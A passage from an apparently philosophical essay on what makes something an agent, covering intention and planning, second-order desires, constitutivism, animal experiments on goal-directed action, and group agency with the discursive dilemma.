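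Such a person responds badly to reasons but is still an agent, as is the tenant with cyclic preferences. So an agent need not be perfectly coherent or respond correctly to reasons, though it may need a much weaker form of each ability. A state that never combined with others to affect what a creature did would not be a belief. On Davidson's view, neither would a state with no connection to the things it was supposedly about. If nothing could have changed the man's mind, not even walking into his own front room next door, it would have been hard to say that he had a belief about where he was.

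A bird that stops pecking at red pellets once they turn bitter meets both of these weaker conditions, at least in a simple way. It responds to a good reason not to peck, though it can't ask itself whether the reason is good.

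## Planning, reflection and self-government

A bird that stops eating red pellets once they turn bitter is responding to the pellet in front of it. Unlike the bird, people can decide on Wednesday where to eat on Saturday, and they can wish they were less greedy. Many philosophers think that a full account of agency has to include these abilities to plan and to reflect on one's own motives, as well as beliefs, desires and means-end reasoning.

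### What an intention adds to a desire

Davidson first tried to explain intentions as beliefs and desires, but later identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this leaves out much of what intentions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who finds holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable but can take only one. This person can't choose by judging which is better. They have to form an intention, which is useful because it ends deliberation that could otherwise go on for ever.

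Suppose Anna has a free weekend and would like to spend it in York or Bath. On Wednesday she decides on York. Her intention *settles* the question, which her desire to see York had not done, so she stops comparing the cities and starts thinking about trains.

Anna believes that she can go on a trip only if she books her ticket by Thursday night. If she intends to go but doesn't intend to book, she lacks what Bratman calls *means-end coherence*. If she merely wanted to go, she could let Thursday pass without being incoherent in this way.

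Her intentions must also be consistent with one another. She plans to join a tour of the cathedral tower at 1:30 on Sunday and to catch the 2:40 train home. Then she reads that the tour lasts an hour. The station is a 20-minute walk away, so she can't reach it before 2:50. She could carry out either intention but not both, so she has to change one of them, though she can go on wanting to do both.

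Anna's intentions must fit her beliefs too. She has planned to visit an art gallery on Saturday, but now learns that it is closed at weekends. She may still want to see the paintings on Saturday, but it would be irrational to intend to see them then while believing that she can't.

Intentions have to *resist reconsideration*, but not in every circumstance. On Friday a friend shows Anna, who plans to go to York, some photographs of Bath. If every photograph made her reconsider where to go, there would be no point in booking a hotel, and nobody could arrange to meet her in York. But if a strike stops all the trains to York, she should think again.

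It is less clear why Anna should stick to a plan when her preferences change. She meant to leave a party at ten on Friday to be fresh for the journey, but at ten she would rather stay. Bratman at first suggested that people should not drop a plan if they will regret it afterwards, as she will if she sleeps through her train. This doesn't explain what would be wrong with switching to Bath on Friday if switching had no drawbacks, since she likes both cities equally. Bratman later answered that people typically want to govern their own lives, which requires a standpoint that stays coherent over time. Other philosophers doubt that switching to Bath would be irrational, and I think they are right. Anna would never go anywhere if she switched every hour, but switching once wouldn't stop her from travelling.

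Sergio Tenenbaum argues that we don't need a special state of intention to explain these demands, because they apply to any action with several steps. Others add that someone who buys milk for an omelette is already making the omelette, so the line between intending and acting is largely arbitrary. Even if they are right, the demands still apply to Anna's plans for the tour and the train.

A plan in Bratman's sense commits an agent to later actions, so looking ahead is not enough to have one. The R-Max program searches several steps ahead, but if it searches afresh before every action, its earlier searches don't commit it to anything. Evidence of planning inside a language model may likewise show that the model looks ahead without showing that it is committed to a plan.

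### Wanting to want something

People can carry out their plans well and still wish they had different motives. In 1971, Frankfurt made this the basis of an account of what a person is. P. F. Strawson had defined a person as an individual with both consciousness and bodily characteristics, but, as McDonald explains, Frankfurt objected that this also applies to other animals.

Lecture notes from Pomona College define Frankfurt's terms. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a certain desire to be one's will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug so that he can understand them, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but not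 a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's *unwilling addict* craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When the craving moves him instead, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own". A *wanton* addict has the same craving and may also have a desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which of them moves him. In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict is a person whose will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants, while the wanton is not a person, and neither are animals or young children. Wantons can still reason, and the wanton addict may be very good at working out how to get the drug.

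In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) makes the stronger claim that nobody could have reasons for action without this ability to reflect on their desires. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire gives him no reason to kill him, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. He has to decide whether to accept or reject the desire, and only a desire he accepts can give him a goal. Animals can't accept or reject their desires, so Frankfurt concludes that they have no goals in this sense and make no decisions. They can still behave intelligently, as an insect does when it dodges someone trying to swat it.

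In 1971 Frankfurt had written that some animals appear to deliberate and make decisions. His later view is hard to reconcile with his remark, in the same lectures, that accepting one's desires is "simply the default condition" and usually goes unnoticed. If I can have lunch as a goal without considering whether I want to be hungry, it is not obvious why a cat can't have a bird as a goal. Frankfurt could reply that I am able to reject my hunger and the cat is not. That is a real difference, but it doesn't follow that I used this ability when I went to lunch.

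Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order volition should count as the person's own view, since it is only another desire competing with those the addict already has. If the addict has to endorse his first-order desires before they are truly his, he seems to need a third-order desire to endorse the second-order one, and so on. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. But the question of why that desire counts as the person's own remains even if he decides not to ask it.

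Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. Anger and hunger produce desires whatever we think of their objects, while other desires come from judging that something is worth doing. For Watson, addicts are unfree if a craving moves them to do something other than what they most value.

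This gives the addict's opposition to the drug a better basis than a mere desire about desires. But people don't always side with what they judge most valuable. Frankfurt points out in his lectures that we recognise the value of many things and reasonably take no interest in them. Someone might think learning ancient Greek is more worthwhile than following baseball, and still follow baseball wholeheartedly.

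Watson also accepts that people can act intentionally without being free. The unwilling addict finds a dealer, counts out the money and tries someone else if the first dealer has nothing to sell. He does all this on purpose and for a reason, so he is still able to act even though he isn't free.

### Is the agent missing?

David Velleman thought that cases like the addict's reveal a flaw in the causal theory of action. In a 1992 paper, he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. As they talk, he makes hurtful remarks, and they part in anger. Later he realises that he had wanted to end the friendship and that his remarks served this purpose. Notes from the University of Notre Dame treat this as a case in which an unconscious desire and belief cause someone's behaviour without making it intentional. Velleman could say that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself,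 even if nothing like the climber's nervousness had interfered.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman concluded that a desire and a belief are not enough to make the agent a participant in an action, because people can disown any of the ordinary motives that cause their actions. The causal theory therefore describes only defective actions and leaves out what he calls human action "par excellence". He looked for a mental state that could play the agent's role and that the agent could never disown, because he didn't want to say, as Chisholm did, that the agent is a cause in addition to the events in their mind.

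His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When two other desires conflict, this desire adds its strength to whichever has the better reasons behind it, and that is what it means for the agent to take a side. You can step back from a craving and ask whether to give in to it. But if you ask whether to follow the desire to act on reasons, you are looking for a reason, so that desire is still motivating you.

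Mele replied that the agent is the human being who acts. A desire can't be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide. Mele adds that people who fail to identify with a motive may still be taking part in what they do, though defectively, just as a goalkeeper with a hangover is still playing even if he plays terribly. The causal theory is meant to explain what intentional action is, and Mele thinks it is no objection that the theory doesn't also explain the most admirable kinds.

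Jennifer Hornsby agrees that the agent is the human being, but concludes in *Agency and Alienation* that we should reject the standard causal story. Suppose Jane reads a complete account of the nerve signals involved when an arm rises, and it never mentions a person. She will understand how the arm came to rise, but she won't find anyone raising it. Hornsby proposes instead that someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, and it rises because she tries. Hornsby admits that this is circular. It reminds us to look for a person, but it can't explain what the capacity consists in, which is what the causal theorist wanted to know.

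I think Mele is right that the agent is present even in Velleman's example. If the remarks really served to end the friendship, the speaker chose them for their effect on this friend and would have chosen others for someone else. But this still differs from deciding to end a friendship. Bratman explains the difference without appealing to a desire that nobody can disown. People have policies about their own motives, such as never treating resentment as a reason to hurt a friend. These *self-governing policies* determine which desires someone will count as reasons. They can last for years, which helps to unify the person's life, and the person can revise them. Someone who acts on such a policy governs their own motives much as Anna governs her weekend.

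### Making oneself an agent

Velleman's *The Possibility of Practical Reason* defends the broader view that people can act for reasons only because action has a *constitutive aim*, an aim that all actions share and that sets the standard for their success as actions. Philosophers often compare action with belief, which supposedly aims at truth, so that a false belief fails by a standard that applies to every belief. A similar standard for action might explain what goes wrong when someone dreams all their life of moving to Seattle, finally moves there and completely regrets it. They achieved their aim, but the action still seems to have failed.

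For Christine Korsgaard, the aim of action is to constitute oneself as an agent. She compares a person to a city. If one Spartan attacks an Athenian, it doesn't follow that Sparta is at war with Athens. Sparta goes to war only if its citizens decide on war through their constitution. Similarly, if an impulse simply makes me move, I am not the author of the movement, even though something in me produced it. To be its author, I must choose it on a principle that I am prepared to apply on other occasions. Otherwise there would be no difference between me and whichever impulse happened to be strongest.

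Korsgaard, quoted in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, says that we "constitute ourselves as agents" by choosing according to the principles of practical reason, especially moral ones. Another principle of practical reason is to take the necessary means to your ends. If she is right, these principles apply to anything that acts, whatever it wants, because anything that ignored them completely would not be acting, just as people who pile up bricks with no thought of shelter are not building a house.

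This may seem to make bad action impossible. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, mentions the worry that such a view allows only perfect agents, which would leave nobody to criticise. Korsgaard can answer that a defective action is still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Weakness of will is a harder case. Someone may light a cigarette on purpose while fully convinced that she shouldn't. Korsgaard can call this defective action, but then an action can be intentional without the support of the agent's principles.

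David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. He imagined a *shmagent*, who is very similar to an agent but doesn't aim at self-constitution. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he is therefore not an agent, he can reply that he is happy being a shmagent. The rules of chess specify how a bishop moves, but they don't give you a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks facts about what agency involves likewise can't give anyone a reason to be an agent.

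Ferrero replies that nobody can stand outside agency as they can stand outside chess. You can leave the board to consider whether chess is worth playing, but considering what to do is itself an exercise of agency, and so is playing any other game instead. If the shmagent asks for a reason to be an agent, he is already taking part in the practice of asking for and giving reasons. Ferrero accepts that agency can stop, as it does when people fall asleep or die. Someone can even bring this about deliberately by taking a sleeping pill, but they exercise agency in deciding to take it and in finding a glass of water.

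This shows that a shmagent can't argue his case without acting as an agent, but not yet that he ought to care about agency's standards. If kidnappers forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you could still wonder why you should try to win. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that the objection is much weaker than people have thought, but that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* suggests that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since parents can have reasons to feed their children even if they had no reason to become parents.

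Shmagents also raise a problem about the definition of agency. Suppose one of them plans his weekends, keeps his promises and changes his mind when someone gives him a good argument, but lacks the aim of constituting himself. It would be very odd to say that he has never done anything. The more closely he resembles an agent, the more likely it is that the missing aim is not essential to agency. Kieran Setiya denies that all actions share an aim, and thinks each aims only at its own particular end.

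Ferrero's reply doesn't depend on any particular aim. It requires only that full-fledged agents can respond to reasons and can ask for and give them, so it doesn't apply to a spider, which never asks for reasons.

### Which of these does an agent need?

*Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog, so it retreats and waits to see whether the dog will leave. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend frowns. She realises that the apple belongs to her friend, thinks it would be wrong to take it and decides not to. O'Brien supposes that the cat can't judge that continuing would be a mistake, or see itself as having a choice. But it has desires, takes in new information and changes what it does accordingly. O'Brien suggests that the cat and the child are both intentional agents, and that the abilities to recognise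 reasons and to decide between options may mark out narrower kinds of agent.

The cat therefore needs no long-term plans or second-order volitions to be an agent, but a rational agent needs a little of what Bratman describes. Someone who can't remember anything for more than ten minutes can still put the kettle on because she wants tea. She has to keep to that aim until the tea is ready, and something would be wrong with her attitudes if she intended to make tea but didn't intend to heat any water. She doesn't have to be able to plan a weekend. That ability greatly extends what an agent can achieve, and it may not be unique to people, since Kaufmann has argued that chimpanzees plan in a way that meets Bratman's conditions.

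Second-order volitions are not necessary for rational agency. The wanton addict acts for reasons, and his intentions are incoherent if he intends to spend all his money this afternoon and buy the drug tonight. His lack of second-order volitions bears on whether he is a person in Frankfurt's sense and whether he is *autonomous*, meaning that he governs himself. Bratman's self-governing policies also concern autonomy.

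Korsgaard is right that an action must belong to the agent as a whole. But when a macaque searches for raspberries, its executive system may provide enough unity for the search to belong to the whole animal, even if the macaque has never adopted a principle. Choosing on principles matters more for being able to justify one's actions to other people. Velleman is also right that a rational agent must be responsive to reasons, but this responsiveness could consist in how its beliefs, desires and intentions work together, without a separate desire to act on reasons.

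O'Brien suggests that intentional agency also requires some independence from the desires that biology or a designer has supplied. Independence is not enough by itself. She imagines a computer that, in a certain state, has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. The designer no longer determines what the computer does, but it is not clear that the computer controls its own behaviour either. In another of O'Brien's examples, a child leaves an apple because it is her friend's. If she had left it because of a similar random process in her brain, she would not have been governing herself.

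## Experiments on goal-directed action in animals

An experimenter can test why a rat presses a lever by changing what the lever does, or how much the rat wants the food, and seeing whether the rat keeps pressing. In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's behaviour by beliefs and desires only if it meets two criteria. The behaviour must depend on whether it causes the outcome (the *belief criterion*) and on how much the animal now wants that outcome (the *desire criterion*). Larry's trip to the barber would meet both criteria, since he would have stayed at home if he had heard that Gus had retired, or if he had already had a haircut.

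Psychologists check for the belief with a procedure called *contingency degradation*, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter starts giving it the same food whether or not it presses. Suppose a pellet used to arrive in 5% of the seconds in which the rat pressed and never at other times, and now arrives in 5% of all seconds. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. Rats press less after this change. They might just be less hungry, so some experimenters teach rats two actions that earn different foods, then make only one of the foods free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned that food.

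### A food the rat no longer wants

Dickinson and his colleague C. D. Adams published the classic test of desire in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, one group ate the pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, they ate fewer pellets. A second group had the same pellets and injections, but at separate times, so these rats had no reason to associate the pellets with illness. When the rats could press the lever again, the group that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill.

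The lever delivered no food during the final test. If it had, the bad taste of the pellets could have put the rats off pressing even if they had no idea beforehand what the lever would bring. Without food, they could press less only by combining two things they had already learned, that pressing brings pellets and that these pellets are bad. They had learned these at different times and had never experienced a press followed by a bad pellet.

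In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues gave rats a single rod that they could push left for one food or right for another. After one of the foods lost its value, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. Disgust at the rod would have reduced pushing in both directions, so the result counts against the objection that rats avoid the lever merely because it reminds them of something disgusting.

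Some experiments on hunger count against another possibility, that a drive such as hunger controls the pressing and the rat has no desire for the food in particular. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* explains that rats that learned to press while hungry press less when well fed only if they have already eaten that food on a full stomach. Hungry rats learned to earn pellets with one action and a sugar solution with another. Similarly, when they were thirsty instead, they worked harder for the solution only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

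Rats therefore seem to learn by tasting what a food is worth to them in a particular state, and to act on that estimate even when it is out of date. This looks more like a desire than a drive, because the rat can be wrong about how much it will enjoy the food. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) uses the thirsty rats as an example of a likely false negative. A researcher who left out the tasting would find that thirst made no difference and might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution.

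*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, is more doubtful about desires. It suggests that psychologists introduced desires, drives and needs because people's surroundings don't fully determine what they do. But both groups of rats in the 1981 experiment faced the same lever in the same conditions, and had learned the same thing about what it did. They differed in how they valued the pellets, whether or not we call that a difference in desire.

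### From goal to habit

The rats that disliked the pellets pressed less, but they didn't stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, presents this as a puzzle. It is hard to see why the value of the food affects pressing at all if pressing is a habit, or why the rats press for food they don't want if it is goal-directed. Butterfill answers that habitual and goal-directed processes both influence the same action. Strictly speaking, then, "habitual" describes the process behind the press rather than the press itself.

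Practice can make behaviour less sensitive to the value of its outcome. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Making the food unpleasant reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, which kept pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that the effect of tasting the food on a full stomach also depended on how much training the rats had received.

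However, long training does not always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Dickinson's later explanation may account for the conflict. A rat that presses constantly no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it may lose track of the fact that pressing matters. A rat that has to choose between two actions keeps experiencing what happens when it doesn't do one or the other.

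Klossek and colleagues tested this idea with preschool children in 2011. The children could perform two actions, each of which played a different video clip. One group had both actions available during training, while the other had only one at a time, and the researchers matched how often the two groups performed each action. The children then watched one of the clips until they were tired of it. In a later test with both actions available, the children who had trained with a choice favoured the action that played the other clip, while the rest performed the two actions equally often. The amount of practice can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups.

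The evidence about long training in adults is mixed. In a 2009 study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full of it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not produce habits. Outside the laboratory, people do seem to act out of habit. Butterfill cites a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than others did, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it.

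Butterfill uses such cases to question the view that every action is suitably related to an intention. One reply is that someone who didn't intend to finish the popcorn may still have intended to take each handful. Even if this reply fails, eating popcorn is obviously something the person does, so a creature can fail the desire test and still be acting. Failure shows only that the current value of the outcome isn't controlling that behaviour at the time. A rat might pass the test after a week of training and fail it after a month.

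### The chicks that chased their food away

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an experiment in which 40 hungry chicks had to reach a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did whenever they moved. The chicks were a few days old when testing began and had already learned to eat from the cup while it was stationary. For 20 chicks the cup moved half as far as they did, and for the other 20 it moved twice as far.

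Suppose the cup is 20 cm in front of a chick. If the cup moves in the same direction as the chick but half as far, the chick will catch it after walking 40 cm. If the cup moves twice as far, a chick that walks 10 cm towards it will end up 30 cm away from it, and running would only widen the gap faster. To get the food, the chick has to walk 20 cm in the opposite direction, which brings the cup back 40 cm to where the chick is.

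Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and one minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it.

| | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moved | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| All the visible surroundings moved | 94% | 22% |

The chicks that failed were quick and motivated, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned off the mechanism at the end, every group reached the stationary cup in at least 96% of trials.

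Hershberger concluded that a chick chooses what to approach but not how its legs move to get there. Normally, its legs move to make the food cup look larger, and any error leads to a correction. This is the kind of guidance Frankfurt described, and in ordinary surroundings a chick guided this way looks just like one that knows how to get food. The experiment reversed the effect of walking, so each correction increased the error.

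In the group whose surroundings moved, one chick did much better than the others, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It kept its head up and stepped sideways until it was level with a piece of glittery tape above the cup, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. It had found a way to avoid approaching the cup by sight, but had not learned to reverse that approach.

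Heyes and Dickinson took the experiment as evidence against the idea that chicks approach food because they believe that approaching will get it. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did get food in about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied with results from a pigeon. A light had always signalled food, so the pigeon pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and this made it resume pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Occasional rewards for pecking can't explain the pattern, because pecking was never rewarded.

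This is good evidence that the pigeon's pecking wasn't caused by a belief that pecking would bring food. It makes the same explanation more plausible for the chicks, but failing to reverse a movement doesn't always show that a belief is missing. Someone who rides a bicycle with its steering reversed will probably fall off, even if they know how it works. But they will then get off and push, whereas almost none of the chicks with the fast-moving cup found an alternative that kept working. The chicks were very young and had hardly walked anywhere before, so the result may not apply to adult hens.

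### The wasp that checks her burrow

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of an insect whose behaviour seems purposeful until someone interferes. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the nineteenth century, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went inside again. Fabre did this 40 times, and she checked the burrow every time.

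Philosophers and cognitive scientists often repeat this story to show that insects follow fixed routines. But Fred Keijzer pointed out in 2013 that they usually leave out the rest of Fabre's report. When Fabre tried the same trick on wasps from another colony, some dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later researchers also found that the behaviour varied.

Even the wasp that checked 40 times might not have been behaving mindlessly, and repetition alone can't show whether she was. Pilots who are interrupted in the middle of a checklist sometimes start again from the beginning, because missing a step is much worse than repeating one. To find out whether a wasp checks in order to protect her young, we would need to change the value of checking, for example by making every burrow safe and seeing whether she eventually stops.

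### Which animals have passed

According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rodents, primates and some birds are sensitive both to whether their actions cause an outcome and to how much the outcome is worth. This doesn't mean that every other species has failed, because the tests require an animal that researchers can train to do something for a reward. *Animal emotion* explains that this training is difficult because animals often respond to a signal for food with the movements they would use on the food itself. The movements then look like a way of getting a reward, though the animal would make them anyway. In a well-known case from 1961, tame raccoons that were supposed to drop coins into a box for food rubbed the coins together instead, as if they were washing food.

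Other evidence of intelligence doesn't replace these tests. *Portia* spiders, which complicate Frankfurt's argument about spiders and intentions, can choose a route to prey even if they will lose sight of it on the way. *Mind and Reality* describes an experiment in which a spider looked around from the top of a pole, then had to climb down and choose which of two other poles led to the prey. It chose the right one significantly more often, with no previous experience of the route. This suggests that the spider looks ahead, but not that it would stop pursuing the prey if the prey had made it ill.

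Allen and Bekoff also object that an animal may have beliefs that don't show up in these tests. A bee might represent where the flowers are even if nobody can train it to press a lever for nectar. Heyes and Dickinson answer that unless such a state can produce behaviour that makes sense given its content, we can't tell whether it has any content for the bee. They also point out that evolution makes much behaviour look rational in an organism's normal surroundings. Sunflowers turn towards the light and mimosa leaves fold up at a touch, so we need a way to decide when *not* to attribute beliefs.

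They are right that we have to see how an animal copes when its surroundings change in unusual ways. But their two tests are not the only way to do this, and they accept that no single experiment is decisive. If a rat fails, it may lack a belief or a desire, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Passing shows that information about the effects of the rat's action, and about their value, helps to control what it does. That is strong evidence that the rat acts for a reason in the modest sense that applies to programs with a model, but it doesn't show that the rat can think about its reasons.

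### Can there be reasons without language?

Davidson would not have accepted any lever-pressing experiment as evidence that a rat has beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* distinguishes three of his arguments. One is that we can't say exactly what an animal believes. Suppose a dog chases a cat and then barks up an oak tree. We might say the dog believes that the cat is up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, nothing the dog does seems to settle whether it believes that the cat is up the oldest tree in sight.

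Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, replies to similar worries about a dog's beliefs about a squirrel. People associate squirrels with things that mean nothing to a dog, such as being related to rats. But if we find out which differences dogs can detect and what they associate with what, we can describe the dog's belief in our own words and say which of our associations don't apply. The description may be long, but that is no reason to think the belief doesn't exist.

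Davidson's argument from holism relies on his view that nobody can have one belief without many others. His main argument goes further, in two steps:

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief, because it must understand that it could be wrong.
2. Only a creature that interprets what others say can have this concept, because it learns the difference between what someone thinks and what is true by communicating with them.

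If so, animals without language have no beliefs and, in Davidson's view, no intentional actions either. He supported the first step with the example of surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false.

The first step is weaker. An animal can discover that the world isn't as it expected without thinking "my belief was false", just as a rat can revise how much it values a food by tasting it. Three-year-olds often fail tests of whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs, yet few people doubt that three-year-olds have beliefs. Davidson could say that these children partly grasp the concept of belief, but then it is less clear why an animal that corrects its mistakes doesn't partly grasp it too.

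Hans-Johann Glock replies that a reason is usually a fact, not a state of mind. A dog may run to the door because its owner is outside. To act for that reason, it has to notice that its owner is there and be able to respond to that fact in light of what it wants, but it doesn't have to think about its own beliefs. Its reasons are limited to the sorts of facts it can detect, so it can't run to the door because its owner is coming home next Tuesday.

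In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts part of Davidson's holism. On her view, for a reason to be the animal's own, it must be connected to other things the animal knows and wants, and the animal must be able to make mistakes. But the connections need not extend to everything the animal can think about. An animal can have an "island of practical rationality", acting for reasons in one kind of situation without being able to apply the same reasoning elsewhere. The rats in the 1981 experiment seem to meet both requirements to a limited extent. They combined what they knew about the lever with what they knew about the pellets, and the experiments on hunger show that rats can be wrong about what a food is worth.

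Hurley suggests that some reasons may be available to an animal only when it is using symbols, or only in its social life. A 1995 experiment by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson with chimpanzees shows how this could work. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets but received the other, so it had to point to the smaller amount to get more. Like Hershberger's chicks, the chimpanzees kept going for what they wanted and so failing to get it. But they had already learned to use numerals, and when the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals, the chimpanzees pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward.

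The chimpanzees could therefore act on the rule when they saw a "2" and a "6", but not when they saw two sweets and six sweets. Davidson might take this as a sign that they never really understood the rule, but people's reasoning depends on context too. Many of us find it much easier to turn down a cake on a menu than one on the table.

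## Drawing the boundary of an agent, from groups to language models

If a chimpanzee follows a rule with numerals but breaks it with sweets, we can call its behaviour inconsistent. If two different chimpanzees had produced those results, there would be no inconsistency to explain. Every test of agency therefore depends on knowing which beliefs, goals and movements belong to the same agent. With an animal, we can usually tell from its body. It is harder to tell with a committee, which has no body of its own, or with a language model, which may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once.

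### What could hold an agent together

The simplest answer is that an agent's boundary is its body. Metapsychology's *The Bounds of Agency*, a review of a book by the philosopher Carol Rovane, describes the *animalists*, who hold that a person just is an animal. The body is a good but imperfect guide for animals such as rats and spiders. The electrode that McAdam's terrier swallowed, for example, was inside the dog's body but was not part of the agent. If we draw the boundary at the body, we also rule out group agents without having examined any groups.

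We could instead draw the boundary around a shared stock of beliefs and goals. Suppose Priya believes that the last bus leaves at ten, and Tom wants to catch it. Her belief won't get him to the stop on time unless she tells him. If Tom had the belief himself, he could act on it without any conversation. So perhaps states belong to one agent if they can combine directly to produce action. But people keep some of their beliefs apart. Davidson describes a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not, and we don't count this man as two agents.

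In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane argues that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity. On this view, a human being is one person if he is committed to resolving conflicts among his own beliefs and aims. Priya and Tom can disagree about whether restaurants should open on Mondays without having to settle it. But if they run a restaurant together and have promised the same table to two parties, they have to resolve the conflict. Rovane concludes that many human beings could make up one group person, and that one human being could contain several persons, each with its own projects.

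The second possibility is probably rare, because a body can be in only one place at a time. A human being with two sets of projects will soon have to reconcile or choose between them. This need may explain why each human body usually has one rational point of view. The need is much weaker for a computer program, since many copies can run at once.

The commitment Rovane requires is also more than a minimal agent needs. A rat makes no commitments, but its knowledge about a lever combines with its knowledge about the pellets, and that is enough to attribute both pieces of knowledge to the rat.

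### From a robot to a court

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for agency that mention neither bodies nor commitments. As Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports them, an agent has:

1. states that represent how things are;
2. states that motivate it, by encoding how it would like things to be; and
3. a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both.

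Pettit illustrates them with a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has to register where a bottle is and which way it is lying, and adjust its wheels, grip and levers to bottles of different shapes and sizes. Its motivating state is whatever makes it lift fallen bottles and leave the others alone. If a group has states with these functions, it is an agent too, even though its members have minds of their own.

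The robot couldn't do its work if it registered the same bottle as both upright and fallen. A group can easily form inconsistent judgments like these, even if every member is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. He legally owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and he broke its terms (*q*).

| | Valid contract (*p*) | Terms broken (*q*) | Owes damages (*p* and *q*) |
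|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's row is consistent but the majority's isn't, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. If the court follows the majority on every question, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the builder broke it and that he owes nothing.

Counting the votes differently won't remove the problem. Take the three statements "*p*", "*q*" and "not both", and suppose exactly two judges accept each. If the court's view on a statement depends only on how many judges accept it, and the same rule applies to every statement, the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent if rejecting a statement means accepting its opposite, because the court would then deny *p*, deny *q*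 and affirm "*p* and *q*". List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002.

So a group that wants to be consistent has to give something up. The court could vote only on *p* and *q* and derive the verdict from those votes, and the builder would pay. It could vote only on the verdict, but then he wouldn't pay and the court would have no agreed reasons. Or it could let Judge A decide everything.

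The court could also require more than a two-thirds majority to accept any statement. In a court of nine judges, this means seven votes, so at most two judges could reject each accepted statement. If the court accepted "*p*", "*q*" and "not both", at most six judges would have rejected one or more of them. At least three judges would then have accepted all three statements, which no consistent judge does. The rule therefore prevents this inconsistency, but it will often leave the court with no view. With only three judges, the rule requires unanimity, and the court in the table couldn't decide anything.

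If the court votes on *p* and *q*, it orders the builder to pay, although two of its three judges think he owes nothing. In another court, Judge A votes as before, but B and C both think that there was no valid contract and that the builder broke its terms. Again, only A thinks he should pay, but this court rejects *p* by two votes to one, so he doesn't have to. The judges' opinions about damages are the same in both courts, yet the courts reach opposite verdicts. This is why List and Pettit deny that a group's attitude to a question is a simple function of its members' attitudes to that question. The group's attitude still depends on its members, but on their opinions about other questions and on how the group combines them.

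### Is it only the members who act?

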